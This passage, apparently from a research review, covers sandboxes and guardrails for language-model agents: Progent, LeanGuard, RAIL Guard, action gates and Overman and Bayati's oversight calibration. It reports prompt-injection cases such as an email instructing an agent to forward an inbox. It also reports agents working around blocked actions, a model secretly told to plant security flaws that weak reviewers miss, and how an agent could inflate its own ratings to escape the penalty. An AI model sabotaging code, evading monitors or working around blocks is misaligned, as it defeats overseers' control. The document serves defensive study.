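| Out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three quarters of the loss came from removing administrator rights. The network and file limits made the permitted set much smaller but added less than 2 points to the loss. The agents seldom gave up sooner under the strict policy, and mostly ran out of time or produced a wrong result.

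Across all 89 tasks, the drop in success rate ranged from 7.1 points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5's smaller drop came with a 167.3% increase in its average cost per task. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose by only 16.0%, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

The losses were also concentrated in the 32 of 82 tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the strict policy, although another solution did. Success on these tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while success on the other 50 fell from 73.8% to 71.8%. An organisation could therefore estimate in advance how much a sandbox would lower an agent's success rate by checking whether the organisation's usual methods still work inside it.

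Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, but not how much harm the restrictions prevented. They also did not test an automatic reviewer, so the results do not show whether a classifier would have hindered the agents less. The agents worked alone, with nobody to grant an exception.

Many agents kept attempting actions that the policy blocked. Under the strict policy, about a third of the runs with complete records (675 of 2,051) included at least one blocked action, and over 90% of all blocked actions were attempts to use the network. Runs that hit the network limit had 10.5 blocked attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit the limit on administrator rights. On the 32 affected tasks, failed runs had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones.

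Repeated attempts are not necessarily defiance, because the agents did not know about the policy. They saw only ordinary errors, such as a refused connection, which a temporary fault can also cause. But agents do sometimes try to get around a block. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found that an explicit prohibition stopped two of three models from doing so but not the third.

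## Tool calls that are denied, explained or rewritten

When a sandbox blocks an action, the agent may see only an ordinary error. A *guardrail*, a program that checks a language-model agent's proposed actions or text, can deny a tool call without comment, but it can also give a reason, advise the agent on how to revise its plan, or rewrite the result. A denial lets the agent choose what to try next, as in Claude Code's auto mode, whereas a rewrite is a correction.

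### A permitted set that changes during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a guardrail that keeps a list of the tool calls an agent may make and updates it as the task goes on. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example,

`allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"`

lets the agent send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, but only to the account "alice". Rules can also forbid calls, and these take precedence. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and no language model takes part in this check.

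Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At the start, the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes also allowing tools that read email, look up the account and send Slack messages. Once the agent finds that the account is "alice", the language model proposes replacing the general Slack permission with the rule above. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

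The language model that updates the list also reads the results of tool calls, so an attacker could try to exploit it. Progent therefore compares each proposed list $P'$ with the current list $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, an update takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P).$$

A logic solver can check this exactly. Restricting Slack messages to "alice" passes the test, but adding the three tools fails it and therefore needs approval from the user or from an automatic setting that acts on the user's behalf.

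Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two prompt injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. They report that the agents did their ordinary tasks about as well with Progent as without it.

The tests approved every expansion automatically, so the 1.0% is little evidence of how much requiring approval helps. The initial list alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and careful human review of the initial list and every expansion reduced them to 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a user would see few approval prompts. But a user who approves them out of habit gets no more protection than the automatic setting provides.

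### Denials with and without a reason

Progent's rules check a call's arguments, but not whether a flight has already departed or a customer has agreed to a refund. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) covers such conditions with policies written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Its guardrail allows a call only if some rule permits it, it meets every requirement, no prohibition applies, and every check runs without an error. The paper proves that the program applies the formal policy correctly, but people still have to check that the formal policy matches the company's written one.

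The LEANGUARD evaluation used 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark where agents change a simulated database for a retailer, an airline or a telecom company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted every task under three conditions. The first had no guardrail. In the second, the agent learned only that its blocked call had not run. In the third, it also received the name of the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

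| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later recovered | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

Feedback made the agent significantly more likely to recover a denied action, meaning that it met the missing requirement and then carried the action out (p = 0.02). Feedback also reduced pointless retries. The 2-billion-parameter model tried each denied action 1.9 times on average after bare denials and 1.4 times with feedback.

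The effect of feedback on task success is less certain. Bare denials lowered success significantly compared with no guardrail (p = 0.007), while denials with feedback did not (p = 0.21). But the 2.0-point difference between the two kinds of denial could be chance (p = 0.13). Even if each of the 14 extra recoveries had turned a failure into a success, they would account for only 1.0 of those points, since each condition had 1,390 attempts. The largest model completed fewer tasks with feedback than with bare denials. However, in 35 of the 43 tasks it completed only with bare denials, the agent received no denials in the feedback condition, so feedback cannot explain those failures.

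Many denied actions should never go ahead, so a recovery rate of 9.1% is not necessarily too low. If a customer has no right to a refund, for example, the best response to a denial is to stop trying.

The content of the policy can matter far more than the wording of a denial. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents received feedback, but it could not help them with tasks that had no permitted solution. In the telecom part of the benchmark, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

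### Rewriting a call or an answer

A guardrail that identifies why a call failed can sometimes fix the call. Suppose an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller purchase, the guardrail could change 70 to 40. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such an edit and returns it with a proof that the policy permits the edited call.

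They ran the program on the 1,613 calls that LEANGUARD's policies denied on τ²-bench. In 252 of them, the problem was the value of an argument, and the program found a permitted edit for 88 of those, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of the other calls needed something that no edit could supply, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval. This limits how much an overseer can achieve by correcting one call at a time.

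The agents never received these edits, so the test does not show whether the edits would have helped. Agents completed the task in 16 of the 22 cases where they later made the same change themselves, and in 7 of the other 66. The difference may only mean that agents find such changes more often on easier tasks.

Proving that an edited call is permitted also doesn't show that the customer would agree to it. In 64 of the 88 edits, the program redirected a refund to the original payment method. A customer who wanted the money on a gift card might prefer to keep the item. The policy's author has to specify which edits preserve the user's intention, and the agent should probably ask the customer before making a change like this.

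*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) measured the effect of rewriting written answers rather than tool calls. An automatic evaluator scored 4,276 answers from four models on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. The 426 answers with an overall score below 7 out of 10 went through three kinds of repair, with up to three attempts each. Another language model rated how useful the results were.

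| Method | Reached a score of 7 | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0% | 4.70 |
| Same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The separate model reached the required score far more often, but its answers were about 22% less useful and differed more from the originals in meaning. Feedback to the original model helped less but did not reduce usefulness.

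The evaluator that supplied the feedback also decided which answers passed, so some of the 96.9% may reflect text that scores well without being better for the reader. The evaluator marked down more than 80% of all answers on transparency, accountability and inclusivity. When Verma and colleagues counted only the other five qualities, revision by the original model succeeded 86.6% of the time and trying again without feedback succeeded 79.8% of the time, so the advantage of revision was much smaller.

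RAIL Guard checks each tool call before execution and can return a blocked call to the agent with feedback, but it does not rewrite calls. In 1,600 runs per condition, agents carried out unsafe calls in 10.6% of runs without a guardrail, 7.7% with checking alone and 7.1% with checking and feedback. The small gain from feedback was not significant (p = 0.614).

But agents attempted only 31 revisions in those 1,600 runs, so feedback could have changed the outcome of at most 1.9% of them. The experiment had too few revisions to show whether they help. None of the 31 attempts led to a different unsafe call, which is mildly reassuring.

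### Advice on repairing a plan

Feedback should be most useful when a plan is only partly unsafe. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, the user's original request is still legitimate, and a guardrail that ends the task stops the attack but leaves that request unfinished. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter guardrail model to sort an agent's proposed steps into three groups. *Proceed* lets the step run, *refuse* ends a harmful task, and *update* sends the plan back to the agent for revision with a written explanation of what is wrong. The guardrail also checks the revised plan, and the task stops if three attempts fail to resolve the problem.

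They tested it on ASB with four agent models. The table shows the average results for attacks hidden in the results of tool calls.

| Guardrail | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% | 3.6% |
| Same three options, before training | 5.4% | 26.5% | 53.2% |
| Same three options, after training | 7.8% | 72.7% | 16.1% |

Even with *update* as a third option, the untrained guardrail tended to refuse plans that the agent could have repaired. Training made it choose *update* more often, which rescued many tasks but let slightly more attacks through. About 93% of updates needed only one revision before the guardrail reached a final decision.

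The gain in completed tasks came mostly from agents that were easy to hijack. Qwen3-32B completed 1.6% of its tasks without the guardrail and 61.6% with it. GPT-5.1 improved only from 70.4% to 72.8%, although successful attacks on it fell from 27.4% to 11.4%.

Corrective feedback can also fix ordinary mistakes, such as a missing customer number. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that either passes a call or returns feedback, and blocks the call permanently after two failed retries. Without the guardrail, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 scenarios. With it, the model passed 30 of those but failed 2 it had passed before. Safety instructions in the model's system prompt made almost no difference. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered the guardrail, wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, so the guardrail may have judged calls by the same standards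 as the grader.

An agent can also ignore advice. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the consequences of an action. In one design, the agent could consult the prediction and decide for itself what to do. In the other, the guardrail blocked actions it predicted to be risky and asked the agent to revise them.

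On office-style digital tasks, optional advice changed each model's safety score by between −3.4 and +2.6 points out of 100. Compulsory checks raised the score for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction. With these checks, one model's task completion also fell from 85.7 to 77.3. On simulated household tasks, compulsory checks raised the share of tasks completed safely for one model and lowered it for the other three.

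Zhao and colleagues also found that some safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the predictions. So when an agent behaves better after feedback, it may not have used the content of that feedback. It may have become more careful just because the feedback prompted it to reconsider.

### When blocking an action rescues the task

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where simple restrictions improved performance, whereas the strict sandbox reduced it for command-line agents. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any correctly formatted call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. If an agent cancels a reservation that is not eligible for cancellation, the tool reports no error. The agent may tell the customer that the cancellation succeeded, but the task has failed because the database is now wrong. With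 GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

The researchers added four fixed checks, which they call gates. Before each change, a short program compared the proposed call with the database and returned a reason if it blocked the call. The gates covered cancellations, baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent had not yet read.

With gates, the share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a second experiment with 750 attempts. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of the tasks on all five attempts, up from 8% without gates. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers did not repeat that test.

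Blocking an action helps here because it makes a silent mistake visible while the agent can still change course. In one task, a customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation. In tests with two models, agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without gates succeeded at most once in 16. The gate used facts from the database, so the customer's story did not affect it.

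The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. In a version with five gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 percentage points. A fixed program gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong. Correct blocks did not always help either. In one task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

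LEANGUARD's results on the same benchmark suggest that the benefit is limited. With feedback, its agents completed 71.2% of airline tasks, compared with 68.8% without a guardrail, but their success on retail tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, so there are fewer silent errors to prevent. The agents also made fewer such errors overall. Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 attempts without a guardrail, so there were few tasks a guardrail could rescue.

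Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the airline's policy and tested them on only one set of tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. They also didn't compare explained denials with unexplained ones, so some of the improvement may come from the explanation rather than the block.

### One setting from free choice to prescription

A guardrail doesn't have to treat each action as either permitted or forbidden. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let an agent choose freely but charge it for departing from a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score every option. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is the total difference between its scores and those of the default $a_0$:

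$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i |q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. If $U(s,a)$ is the agent's own rating of the action, the system executes the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a)-\lambda\,\Delta(s,a).$$

The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the overseers' concern counts. Suppose a coding agent offers three versions of a software fix, and the default is the minimal one. The table shows each version's value at three settings of $\lambda$, with the winner in bold.

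| Fix | $U$ | $\Delta$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.4$ | $\lambda=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.00 | 2.0 | **1.00** | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.30** | 0.20 |
| Minimal (default) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.25** |

At $\lambda=0$, the agent gets its favourite option. From 0.5 upwards, the result is always the default, which amounts to prescribing a single action. Between these values, the agent's preferences still affect the choice, and it can get an option that worries the overseers if it values that option enough.

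Nobody has to pick $\lambda$ by hand. The designer chooses a target rate of harm $\alpha$, and after each action the system sets

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, and $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action thus cancels out 19 harmless ones, which pulls the rate toward one in twenty.

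Adding up the adjustments shows why the rate of harm stays under control. After $n$ actions, starting from $\lambda_0$, the average harm is exactly

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda_n-\lambda_0}{\eta n}.$$

Above some value $\bar\lambda$, the default is always chosen. The default does no harm by assumption, so $\lambda$ then falls. It can therefore never exceed $\bar\lambda+\eta$, provided it starts below that value, and the last term shrinks toward zero or below as $n$ grows. If $\bar\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ starts at 0, a 5% target guarantees a rate of at most about 5.9% over 300 actions. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the situations.

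Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each. In about half of the problems, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten reviewers, all instances of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the fixes without knowing what to look for. Each reviewer saw the proposed code and four random files from the project.

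For comparison, the last column of the table shows the expected result of choosing at random between the thorough and minimal fixes, in proportions that would produce the same rate of flaws.

| Setting | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved | Solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
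| 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The calibration kept the rate of flaws at or below each of these targets. But the system solved only one to four more problems out of 300 than the random mix (about 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points). The reviewers were evidently not much better than chance at telling flawed fixes from sound ones. The formula can limit the rate of harm even with poor overseers, but it does so by using the default more often.

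Better-informed overseers seem to make the method more useful. In a text adventure game, five reviewers each watched for a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as harm or dishonesty. With a 15% target, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. The average reward was about the same (55.5 with oversight and 54.0 without). Always choosing the least harmful action earned 35.0.

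The penalty applies to any difference from the default, so it also discourages actions that the overseers consider safer than the default. An agent that supplies its own ratings could also exploit the formula. If it multiplied all of them by ten, $\lambda$ would have to be ten times as high to restrain it equally, and the agent could do more harm until $\lambda$ reached that level.

The guarantee also requires somebody to find out after each action whether it did harm. In the software test, the researchers knew which fixes contained a planted flaw, but a company might not discover one for months. Overman and Bayati show that short delays and random errors in this information weaken the guarantee only slightly. They consider the method less suitable for rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. A 5% target may be acceptable for clumsy code, but not for deleting a customer database.
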